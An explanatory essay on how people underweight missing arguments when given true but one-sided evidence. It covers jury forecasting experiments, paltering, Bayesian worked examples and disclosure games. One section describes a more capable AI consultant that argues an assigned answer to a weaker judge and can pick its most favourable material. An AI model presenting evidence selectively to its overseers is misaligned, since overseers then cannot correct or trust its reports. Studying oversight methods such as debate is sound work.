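# One-sided true evidence: why people underweight the arguments they have not heard, and what this means for overseeing AI

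## What it means to adjust for evidence you have not seen

One-sided evidence is a set of accurate facts or arguments that all favour one answer, when others favouring the opposite answer exist but the audience does not see them. Suppose a listener hears about a custody dispute only from the father, who says truthfully that he earns more than the mother and can provide better for the child. The mother could answer that she has more time and would give the child more attention. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, use this dispute to point out that a listener who knows half the case is missing should clearly compensate, but that how to do so is much less clear. The listener might try to imagine the mother's arguments, or might simply estimate which parent probably has the stronger case. Either way, the listener is guessing and may adjust far too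 little or far too much.

The father in this story has not lied. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering, which is making true statements to create a false impression, from making false statements and from staying silent about something relevant. In its example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her, truthfully, that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten strongest had interviews, leaving her to conclude that others are waiting for the job. One-sided evidence often misleads in this way, but the person presenting it need not intend to deceive. A defence lawyer openly presents one side, and everyone in court knows it. The father may simply believe that money is what matters. The motive does not change the listener's calculation, provided that the speaker would have presented the same facts either way.

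Samples can also be lopsided by accident. If the patients who take a new drug happen to be healthier, the drug will look better than it is, even though nobody has picked the results. With an advocate, the listener knows in advance which side the evidence will favour, as with the father's facts. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that selection can make an experiment more or less accurate for an evaluator who anticipates it, depending on how the data are distributed.

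An advocate can tilt true evidence by selection, which means showing the most favourable items from a larger pool, or by concealment, which means showing fewer items than he could. A father who has two minutes to speak and uses them on his two best points is selecting. If he has an hour and stops after two minutes, he is concealing. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives newspapers and advertisers as examples of selection, since their limited space forces them to leave most things out. Checking the facts does not help much against selection. The father can produce his payslips, but no document proves that he has left nothing out, because it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete (Gao, 2022, *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*).

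### What the audience knows

How far an audience can adjust for evidence it has not seen depends on whether it is unaware of another side, has been told that one exists, or has been told how the evidence it saw was chosen.

People who don't know that evidence is missing have no reason to adjust for it. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) created a situation close to this in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They asked 1,261 participants whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side. Participants who read one side rated their information just as adequate, and themselves just as competent to decide, as those who read both. They were also slightly more confident, averaging 71 on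 a 100-point scale against 65. Reading only the arguments for merging raised the share who recommended a merger by 33 percentage points compared with reading both sides, and reading only the arguments for staying separate lowered it by 32. When some of the participants who had read one side were shown the other side's arguments, their average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

The listener in the custody case is in the second state, having been told that another side exists. The participants in Brenner and colleagues' study were in the same state, and they leaned towards the side they had read even though the experimenters repeatedly reminded them that the other side had arguments too. People in this state know that they should discount what they hear, but not by how much.

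To work out how much to discount an advocate's evidence, an audience needs to know what rule the advocate used to choose it and how many items there were to choose from. Experimenters can provide this information. Farina and colleagues told the people judging the evidence how many items the sender held and how many the sender could show. Outside the laboratory, audiences rarely know these things.

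### Ten facts and one advocate

A numerical example shows the difference between these states. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and ten facts bear on it. Each fact favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the rest. Even a false claim will therefore have about four facts in its favour, which its advocate can cite accurately.

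The advocate sees all ten facts, has room to show three, and shows the reader three favourable ones. The advocate would have shown fewer favourable facts only if fewer than three existed, so the reader can infer only that at least three of the ten are favourable.

How much the reader should update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. For example, a ratio of 3 would move the reader from odds of 1 to 1 (50%) to 3 to 1 (75%).

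A trusting reader treats the three facts as a random sample. Each favourable fact then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and three of them together give

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375.

Odds of 3.375 to 1 equal a probability of 77%. The trusting reader multiplied correctly but treated the evidence as a fair sample, without allowing for how the advocate chose it. Economists call this error selection neglect.

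A careful reader asks how likely it was that this advocate would end up showing three favourable facts. That happens whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. (Which three makes no difference, because all ten facts are equally strong.) If the claim is true, the chance of finding only zero, one or two favourable facts among the ten is 0.012, so the advocate can fill the three places with probability 0.988. If the claim is false, the chance of falling short is 0.167, and the advocate succeeds with probability 0.833. The likelihood ratio is

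0.988 / 0.833 = 1.19,

and the careful reader moves from 50% to 54%. Nearly all of the trusting reader's gain has gone. The three facts were very likely to turn up whether the claim was true or not.

The three favourable facts still count slightly in the claim's favour. For about one false claim in six, the advocate could not have found three such facts, and the careful reader now knows that this claim is not one of those. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay about a "clever arguer" who says only true things, warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Adjusting means weighing the facts by the rule the advocate used to select them.

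### The size of the pool

Now keep the three facts exactly as they are and change only the number that the advocate had to choose from.

| Facts available to the advocate | Chance of showing three favourable facts if the claim is true | Same chance if the claim is false | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 54% |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.996 | 50.1% |
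| 50 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 50.0% |

The trusting reader sees the same three favourable facts in every row, so they can't tell the rows apart and answer 77% each time. That is correct in the top row, where the advocate had only three facts and showed them all. When the advocate has fifty facts to choose from, even a false claim will have at least three favourable ones in all but about five cases in a billion. Showing three is then almost no evidence for the claim, and the correct answer is almost exactly 50%.

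So the right adjustment depends on how much the advocate had to choose from, which the audience seldom knows. Farina and colleagues observe that in disclosure generally, the sender often knows how much evidence there was to choose from when the receiver does not. The father can draw on years of marriage, and the listener doesn't know how many incidents he passed over.

A reader who is unsure about the size of the pool can still do better than guess. Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the advocate had three facts or fifty. An advocate with fifty facts can almost always produce three favourable ones, whereas an advocate with only three usually cannot, so seeing three favourable facts should raise the reader's probability for the fifty-fact pool from 50% to 88%. Weighting the 77% for a pool of three and the 50% for a pool of fifty by these updated probabilities gives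 53%. A simple average gives about 64%, which is too high because it leaves out this evidence about the pool's size.

This is hard on advocates who really did have only three facts. They have shown everything, and their evidence supports 77%, but a reader who reasons correctly gives them 53%. Gao finds the same effect in a more general model, where people with little data disclose all of it and still face the scepticism that others have earned. The reader is being fair, because they can't tell these advocates from ones who had more facts and showed only three.

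### The rule behind the choice

The reader needs to know the advocate's rule for choosing which facts to show, as well as the size of the pool. Suppose the pool again holds ten facts, but the advocate has no limit of three and would have shown every favourable fact. Three favourable facts now mean that the other seven were unfavourable. Each unfavourable fact divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves a likelihood ratio of 0.20 and a belief of 16%. The reader should now think the claim is probably false, even though the three facts shown and the size of the pool are the same as before.

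*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works through a similar case from Yudkowsky's essay. A biased coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A truthful reporter flips it ten times and mentions that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter would have reported those three flips however they landed, the chance that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the chance is 0.06. Davis adds that a selective reporter can find support for almost any conclusion in a long enough series. For example, a coin that comes up heads 99% of the time will still produce about a hundred tails in ten thousand flips, and a reporter can truthfully list all of them.

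When an advocate is free to keep talking, the listener also learns something from when he stops. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the listener's estimate should climb with each point and then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener then learns that no more points are coming. A time limit makes this inference much weaker, because a father who stops when his two minutes are up may still have more to say.

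In general, a listener should update on the fact that the speaker chose to say something, as well as on what the speaker said. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host opens a door that the contestant did not pick and shows that there is no prize behind it. If the host always opens a losing door, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host would have opened that particular door whatever was behind it, switching gains nothing. In *Updating Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern trace the wrong answers in such puzzles to calculations that leave out the host's rule for choosing a door, and show that including the rule corrects them. They also concede that it is not always clear what the probabilities are once the rule is included. The custody listener likewise has a correct formula but lacks the numbers to put into it.

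### When the advocate is an AI

The same difficulty arises for people who have to rely on an AI that knows more than they do. An overseer, or judge, is the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether to accept what a more capable AI says. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of supervising a more capable AI. In a consultancy, one AI or human adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenters have assigned. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge.

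Consultancy is the closer of the two to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer outside the laboratory is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call consultancy one-sided even when the AI chooses which answer to defend, because the judge receives no independent challenge to that answer. Like the reader with three favourable facts, the overseer has to estimate how much supporting material the adviser had to choose from, and the adviser may be able to find far more of it than the overseer could.

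## The view that people adjust too little, even when told of the other side

Brenner and colleagues tested how people judge a legal dispute after hearing only one side, and concluded that they generally discount what they hear too little. Nobody can calculate the right discount, but people might still have got it about right on average, with some discounting too much and others too little. There were already hints of this bias in legal practice. Observers of mock trials, in which lawyers rehearse a case, had noted that the strength of the opposing case often surprises and dismays the client, even when the client knew in outline what was coming.

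### The arrest of David Thornton

One case in the study concerns David Thornton, a union representative who visited a Thrifty Drug store to talk to employees on the shop floor, as he had always done. A manager told him to see them in a back room during their breaks instead. The union contract allowed the store to insist on this, but it never had. Thornton said he would rather face arrest than change his routine, and the manager called the police. He spent a short time in a holding cell before the authorities dropped all charges, and he sued the store for false arrest.

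Every participant read this background. The plaintiff's paragraph argued that the manager had changed a three-year-old rule, had never intended to prosecute, and had used the arrest to intimidate a vigorous union man. The defendant's paragraph argued that the contract gave the manager the right to make the demand and that the recent policy change was irrelevant.

Someone who had read only the background could have predicted most of both paragraphs. Brenner and colleagues deliberately wrote the arguments without new facts or ingenious reinterpretations, so that a reader who saw one side could easily imagine the other. The Thornton arguments don't quite meet this standard, because only the defendant's paragraph includes the store's reason for ending the old practice, which was the time it took. Still, a reader who didn't see that paragraph missed very little information.

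The six cases were simplified versions of real ones. Two were civil, two were criminal and two were about child custody. In the first experiment, 34 students at San Jose State University acted as jurors, reading both sides of every case and voting individually, without discussion. About a hundred other students read the background for every case. They also read the plaintiff's side for two cases and the defendant's side for two others, but only the background for the last two. (In the criminal cases "plaintiff" means the prosecution, and in the custody cases it means the mother.) These students then estimated how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The experimenters told them in the instructions, and again at every case, that the jurors had read the arguments for both sides.

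Asking readers for a forecast instead of a verdict gave the question a right answer. It also made them consider people who had seen more than they had. Even a reader who felt sure that Thornton deserved to win had to ask how he would look to someone who had also read the store's reply.

### What the readers forecast

The jurors also forecast how many of 20 other jurors like themselves would vote for the plaintiff. These forecasts show what people predict when they have read everything. The table gives the average forecast in each case.

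| Case | Background only | Plaintiff's side only | Defendant's side only | Both sides | Gap between the one-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (civil) | 11.8 | 15.1 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 (civil) | 10.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| All six | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 2.8 |

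In all six cases, people who had read only the plaintiff's side expected more votes for the plaintiff than people who had read only the defendant's side. On average the two groups differed by 2.8 votes out of 20, and each differed significantly from the people who had read both sides. The gap was nearly six votes in case 1 but only half a vote in case 4.

The jurors voted before they forecast, which might have influenced their forecasts. A second experiment tested this with 54 Stanford students who all read both sides. Those who voted first predicted 11.4 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 10.6 among those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

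The third experiment replaced the short written paragraphs with video. Actors playing the two lawyers argued for nearly four minutes each, and 203 San Jose State students watched one lawyer, both, or neither. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who heard only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9. The gap between the one-sided groups grew to 4.9 votes, partly because the videos covered only cases 1 and 2, which had already produced an average gap of 3.6 votes with written arguments. The fuller, spoken arguments may explain the rest of the growth.

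Brenner and colleagues also asked why the gap was large in some cases and almost absent in others. They found that it was largest when the two sides were evenly matched. Across the six cases, the gap's correlation was −0.75 with the difference in how persuasive people found the two sides' arguments, and −0.40 with the size of the jurors' majority. The gap was also larger when both sides' arguments were persuasive (a correlation of 0.46). If this pattern is real, hearing one side misleads people most on close questions, where the other side's arguments could most easily change the answer. But with only six cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does.

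### More confident, but not always less accurate

Participants also gave a low and a high estimate for each case, chosen so that they felt 90% sure the true number of votes lay between the two. A narrow range means the person is confident in the forecast. People who have read one side should give wider ranges than people who have read both, because they are just as unsure how jurors will vote and are also unsure what the other side said.

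People who had seen only one side gave narrower ranges than people who had seen both, when they should have given wider ones. In the first experiment, the average range was 10.4 votes wide for one-sided readers and 11.1 for people who had read both sides. In the video experiment, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at well under a tenth of the width of the range.

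Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends mainly on how coherent the information in front of them is. The plaintiff's case on its own is a coherent story, and adding the defendant's case makes it less so. They cite earlier research by Peterson and Pitz, in which people gave ranges for how many games a baseball team would win in a season. People generally gave wider ranges after learning something that conflicted with what they already knew, such as that a team with good pitching was poor at hitting. In an older study by Oskamp, by contrast, the extra information mostly agreed with what came before, and people became more confident but no more accurate.

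The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Brenner and colleagues describe their one-sided readers as "more confident but generally less accurate", but their results only partly support the claim about accuracy. In the first experiment, people who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true vote by an average of 4.4 votes out of 20, compared with 3.6 for people who read both sides. Those who read only the defendant's side also missed by 3.6. In the video experiment, the one-sided groups missed by 4.8 votes and the two-sided group by 4.4, but the difference was not significant.

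The odd result in the first experiment arose because the people who read both sides also made a mistake. They expected the plaintiff to get 11.3 votes out of 20 on average, whereas the reported errors imply that jurors gave about 9.6. Reading only the plaintiff's side pushed forecasts even higher, while reading only the defendant's side lowered them to 9.5, which happened to be almost exactly right. So the experiment shows that one-sided evidence reliably moves forecasts toward the side people read, but whether this makes them less accurate depends on what people would have forecast after reading both sides.

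### Could a careful reader have made the same forecasts?

A serious objection to calling any of this a bias is that people who lean towards the side they have read may be learning from it. A strong argument for Thornton is evidence about how jurors will vote. Someone who has read only the background doesn't know how good a case his lawyer can make. If the plaintiff's paragraph is better than expected, jurors will probably find it good too, so the reader should raise the forecast.

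The objection is right about any single case. What it can't easily explain is a lean towards whichever side people happen to read, on average, over many cases. *updating on bad arguments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the relevant rule of probability. Write *h* for a hypothesis and *Y* for whatever the reader might be about to observe. Then

p(*h*) = E[p(*h* | *Y*)],

which means that the reader's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs the reader might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. It follows that if a good argument from someone would raise your belief, a bad argument from the same person has to lower it.

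The same rule holds for forecasts of votes. Suppose that a reader of the background expects 10 votes for Thornton and thinks his lawyer's argument is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong argument would raise the forecast to 13, a weak one must lower it to 7, because

½ × 13 + ½ × 7 = 10.

This reader can't expect that reading Thornton's side will move them towards him. The plaintiff's paragraph would have been on the page whatever the jurors thought of him, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the reader's view. Only its quality can be informative, and that could be lower or higher than the reader expected.

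Chance decided which side each participant read, so both groups had the same background and, on average, the same expectations. In any single case, they could still reasonably move apart if the plaintiff and the defendant both argued better than people expected. Over many cases such surprises should roughly cancel, but in the first experiment they did not. Readers moved towards the side they had read in eleven of the twelve comparisons with the background-only forecast (six cases with two sides each). The exception was case 4, where even the defendant's arguments raised the forecast for the plaintiff, from 8.3 votes to 10.9.

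There could still be an explanation other than students adjusting too little. The same researchers wrote all twelve arguments, and students may have expected weak ones and been pleasantly surprised by whichever side they read. The correlation between the gap and the persuasiveness of the arguments fits this explanation too. But the arguments followed closely from the background, so there was little to be surprised by. And a student impressed by the plaintiff's paragraph had good reason to suspect that the same people had written an equally competent reply.

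#### Knowing that a source is slanted, but not by how much

Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, a review of research on how people learn from unrepresentative samples, describe a second way in which a lean can be rational. A viewer might see favourable news about a political party on a channel that could be slanted. If she doesn't know how strong the slant is, she can't tell how much of the good news is due to the channel and how much to the party, so it is sensible to credit the party with some of it. Brundage and colleagues call this selection uncertainty, to distinguish it from selection neglect, and warn that the two are hard to tell apart outside the laboratory.

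In their model the viewer sees a signal *s*, which is the truth plus a slant. She begins with an estimate *μ* and, as far as she knows, the slant is as likely to run one way as the other. Her best estimate after seeing the signal is

*λs* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*,

where *λ* is the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the truth plus the variance of the slant. The less she knows about the slant, the smaller *λ* becomes and the less the signal moves her. But *λ* is always above zero. A researcher who does know that the channel favours the party will therefore find that its viewers lean towards the party, even if every one of them is reasoning perfectly.

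This explains how viewers of partisan television could shift without making an error. It works less well for the jury forecasts, because those readers knew which way their evidence was slanted. Suppose the plaintiff's paragraph, read alone, typically makes a case look four votes better for the plaintiff than it is. A reader whose impression is 14 votes, and who knows about this effect, can subtract four and arrive at 10. Being unsure whether to subtract three or five makes the reader less certain, but it doesn't bias the estimate on average. A reader who thinks the paragraph adds only two votes will arrive at 12. So if readers consistently lean towards whichever side they read, they have underestimated how much a one-sided paragraph would push them. Brundage and colleagues allow that a rational person can underestimate a slant, and perhaps these students had no way to know better. Even if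 they were rational, though, they still adjusted too little.

#### The same pattern, read the other way

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found a very similar pattern and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 124 students at the University of California, San Diego, arguments on public controversies such as animal testing and the death penalty. Each student read six arguments for a position on one issue, six against a position on another, and three of each on a third. Students' opinions moved in the direction of the arguments when all six were on one side, and did not move on average when the arguments were mixed. The more highly students rated the arguments, the further they moved. Bardolph and Coulson take this as a sign that people update sensibly, because evidence should shift beliefs in the direction it supports unless there is reason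 to suspect it.

The experimenters were mainly arguing against a different theory, that people reject unwelcome arguments and harden in their original views. The results do count against that theory, but they don't show that the students allowed for how the arguments had been selected. The experimenters had taken all six from one side of a debate website that also carried plenty for the other side. A student who treated the six as a fair sample would have moved in the same direction as a careful student, only further. Without an estimate of how far a careful student should move, we can't tell from the shift whether the students allowed for the selection.

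Experiments that spell out the selection rule can supply such a figure. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people examples of successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then asked them to bet on a new company. According to Brundage and colleagues, the participants knew that the examples had been picked in this way. Anybody can find a few successful dropouts, so the examples should have had little or no effect on the bets. They had a large effect, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. The participants had money at stake, and they saw no clever argument whose quality might have taught them something. In a laboratory task by the economist Benjamin Enke, which has a precise right answer, about half the participants also made no allowance for numbers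 they knew to be missing.

### How far the jury experiments can carry the claim

These later studies matter because the original is old and no other team seems to have repeated it. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, which lists 182 studies from that decade and the known attempts to replicate them, has no entry for Brenner and colleagues, and there appears to be no direct replication elsewhere. The closest are the team's own repetitions. They found the lean again on video, and again among Stanford students who got no help in a fourth experiment, which mainly tested a way of reducing it. Both repetitions used only cases 1 and 2.

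The small number of cases is a bigger problem than the number of students. The main statistical test in the first experiment treats each forecast as a separate observation. It is therefore good evidence that more students reading the same six cases would produce the same result, but much weaker evidence that the result would hold in other cases. Treating each case as a single observation gives an average gap of about 2.75 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5. The gap probably isn't an accident of these six disputes, but its size in another dispute is very hard to predict.

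The participants were also American students who took part for course credit, with no stake in the outcome and no experience of the task. A judge who hears two sides every day may have learned how convincing the second one usually sounds. The students were predicting other people's verdicts, and someone reaching their own verdict might be swayed more or less by one-sided evidence than they were.

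### Readers whom nobody told

Gehlbach and colleagues did ask for people's own decisions in their study of the proposed school merger. Unlike in the jury experiments, people who read only one side had no warning that anything was missing. About 55% of those who read both sides recommended a merger, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

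That is a gap of 65 points. In the jury experiments the gap was 14 points when converted to a percentage of the 20 votes, and about 25 points on video. This difference does not show that being told about the other side removes most of the effect, because the studies also differ in other ways. A yes-or-no choice exaggerates small differences of opinion, since somebody who leans only slightly towards a merger still counts fully as a vote for it. The articles about the school also left out real considerations, while the legal arguments mostly restated a background that everyone had read. Measuring the warning's effect would require giving two groups the same half of a case and warning only one of them, which neither study did.

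Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their result is obvious, since people with no sign that arguments are missing will naturally think they have enough. They reply that people are often in this position. However, the finding that half-informed readers considered their information just as adequate needs some care, because only one of the scale's five questions was about quantity. The others asked whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and an honest article giving three good arguments for a merger deserves high marks on all of those. When asked directly whether they still had questions about the school's situation, participants in every group answered near the middle of the scale.

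In this study too, people who read only one side were more confident than those who read both. The measure was exploratory, not one of the five predictions that Gehlbach and colleagues had preregistered, but the result agrees with the jury experiments. These readers' confidence is easier to excuse, because three arguments for a merger and none against make the choice look simple, and they had no reason to suspect that it wasn't. The students forecasting jury votes were slightly more confident even though they knew that another side existed.

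Participants also estimated how many people would make the same choice as they had. Those who had read only the arguments for merging said 68% on average, and those who had read only the arguments for staying separate said 65%. The question didn't specify what those people would have read. Both figures are too high for people who had read both sets of arguments, who split 55 to 45, and too low for people who had read the same article, most of whom agreed. Brenner and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants whose votes to predict and what those jurors had read.

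The last of the five predictions failed. Half of the one-sided readers went on to read a second article containing the arguments they had missed, and Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to stick to their first answer. About two-thirds did, but enough switched that both groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the people who had read everything from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast this with a well-known 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with firm opinions read mixed evidence and became more convinced of what they already thought. They suspect their own readers were easier to persuade because the school was fictitious and hardly anyone could have had a view about it beforehand.

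## The view that audiences read silence as bad news

In Brenner and colleagues' study, readers saw half a case because the experimenters had removed the other half. Outside the laboratory, the speaker often decides what to leave out, and a listener can wonder why. Suppose the father in the custody dispute talks at length about his salary but never mentions how many evenings he spends at home. He knows the number, and a high one would help him, so the listener can reasonably guess that it is low.

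Economists have generalized this kind of inference to argue that true but one-sided evidence need not mislead anyone. If the audience treats whatever the speaker leaves out as bad news, the speaker gains nothing by leaving it out.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a law against lying is enough to protect buyers, or whether they also need a law that forces sellers to disclose what they know. In one example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may print any true statement on the label. "At least six apples" is true of a box with six apples or sixty. But a seller with seven apples would earn more by printing "at least seven", so a buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Hagenbach and Saucet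 (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, give a similar example, in which a rational reader of "the student is in the top ten" concludes that the student came tenth.

### Five sellers

Suppose a product's quality runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common. Every seller knows their product's quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

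If all the sellers stay silent, buyers expect the average quality, which is 3. The seller with quality 5 does better by proving it, and so discloses. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 4 at most, so they expect an average of 2.5 from silent sellers, and the seller with quality 4 now wants to disclose as well. The table shows the steps through to the end.

| Qualities still silent | What buyers expect from a silent seller | What the best silent seller would gain by disclosing |
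|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Economists call this unravelling. It can happen immediately, because a buyer who has thought it through expects quality 1 from a silent seller, and sellers who foresee this disclose at once. Only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, so a buyer can learn a seller's quality from silence as well as from a certificate.

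Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who holds many pieces of data and may be as vague as he likes, but may not say anything false. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full truth would. A buyer who reasons correctly must also be right on average, by the same rule of probability that applied to the jury forecasts. If the estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either, so the buyer always reaches the estimate that full disclosure would have produced.

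### What the argument needs

Proof has to be free or nearly free, as the last column of the table shows. If a certificate costs more than 0.5, the seller with quality 2 no longer gains by buying one, and buyers can't tell qualities 1 and 2 apart. If it costs more than 1, they can't distinguish quality 3 from those two either. Some claims are also too complicated to prove. Grossman points out that a doctor would have to give a patient about four years of medical training to explain a contribution to research on ulcers. The doctor could much more easily claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can check that.

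The audience also has to know what the speaker wants. A listener who doesn't know whether the father wants custody or wants to avoid it can't tell whether he is hiding that he spends many evenings at home or that he spends few.

It is harder to meet the condition that the audience knows what evidence the speaker has. Suppose that half of the sellers at every quality level have no certificate and can't prove anything. Sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 can now hide among them. The silent group consists of the half without certificates, whose average quality is 3, plus a tenth of all sellers with a certificate for quality 1 and another tenth with one for quality 2. The average quality of a silent seller is

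(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 = 2.57.

A seller who could prove quality 2 does better by staying silent, while one who could prove quality 3 still discloses, so unravelling stops there. The buyers are right on average, but they pay too much for the worst products and too little for an excellent product whose seller has no certificate.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves more generally that the more evidence an audience expects a speaker to have, the less favourably it responds to anything the speaker shows. A speaker therefore always prefers an audience that expects it to have little evidence. Rappoport connects this to the "CSI effect", named after the television series, in which jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence. A juror who expects DNA evidence will hold its absence against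 the prosecutor.

Milgrom concedes that the main proof takes this condition to an extreme, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second model in the same paper, the salesman has *N* observations, but the buyer can take in only *k* of them. The salesman reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. This buyer reasons like the careful reader in the ten-fact example and isn't fooled on average. But the full truth no longer comes out, because a salesman with a good product can't show enough observations to prove it.

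### A game with secret numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people really reason like this by turning the case of the five sellers into a game. A computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Both players knew that receivers earned more for accurate guesses and that senders earned more when the guess was high. The main sessions had 324 participants, who each played 45 rounds with changing partners.

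The rules met all the conditions about cost, motives and evidence, so only the players' reasoning could stop the unravelling. The unravelling was mostly complete. Senders reported more than 90% of fours and fives and about 80% of threes, but only 45% of twos and 11% of ones.

In the two groups without feedback, the numbers that senders hid averaged 1.73 and 1.80, but receivers guessed 2.24 and 2.28 on average, about half a unit too high. Because these guesses were above 2, senders were right to hide their twos. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, the average of the five numbers. Receivers in both groups lowered their guesses from 3 by about 60% as much as they should have.

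A third group got feedback after every round. The computer told both players the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, and what the receiver had guessed. The table shows how the three groups changed between the first 15 rounds and the last 15.

| Group | Average guess after silence, rounds 1–15 | True average | Average guess after silence, rounds 31–45 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
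| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

The error almost disappeared with feedback. Without feedback, guesses fell a little, but so did the hidden numbers, and receivers in the fixed-role group were no more accurate at the end than at the start.

Other kinds of help did much less. People who switched roles could hide low numbers themselves in some rounds, yet they still overestimated the numbers others hid. Raising the stakes tenfold did not significantly reduce receivers' losses. Jin and colleagues also showed some participants a full count of how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which is enough to work out the right guess. In the group without feedback, the average guess was 2.13 before people saw the count and 2.17 afterwards.

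Even the people who got feedback may have learned less than their guesses suggest. At the end, they estimated that senders had reported 32% of twos, when the true figure was 50%. The groups without feedback made slightly smaller mistakes on the same question. The people who got feedback seem to have learned which number to guess after silence without learning why, so the lesson might not carry over to a new speaker or a new kind of evidence.

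The half-unit error is fairly robust. Jin and colleagues ran further sessions at New York University, where 212 people played without feedback, and found an overestimate of 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the matching group at Harvard.

But the size of the adjustment varies between experiments. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a similar game in which some senders had one secret number and others had two, which they could reveal separately. Revealing one number and hiding the other should make the omission easy to notice. Senders expected receivers to notice it, and disclosed 33% of ones and twos when they had two numbers, up from 17% when they had one. However, receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3 in both versions, as if they inferred almost nothing from silence.

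People are also less sceptical when scepticism would lead them to a conclusion they dislike. In an experiment by Hagenbach and Saucet, senders described a rank to receivers, often vaguely. For some receivers, the rank was their own result in an intelligence test. These receivers were less sceptical than people for whom the rank had no meaning when a sceptical reading implied that they had done badly, but about as sceptical when it implied that they had done well.

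### Fifty balls and room for three

The senders in these games had only one or two facts to show or hide, but an advocate usually has more facts than there is time to present. Farina and colleagues tested Milgrom's second model, in which the sender has to choose which facts to show. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew *N* balls from it, replacing each one. Every ball carried a letter, and the two urns held the letters in different proportions.

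| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

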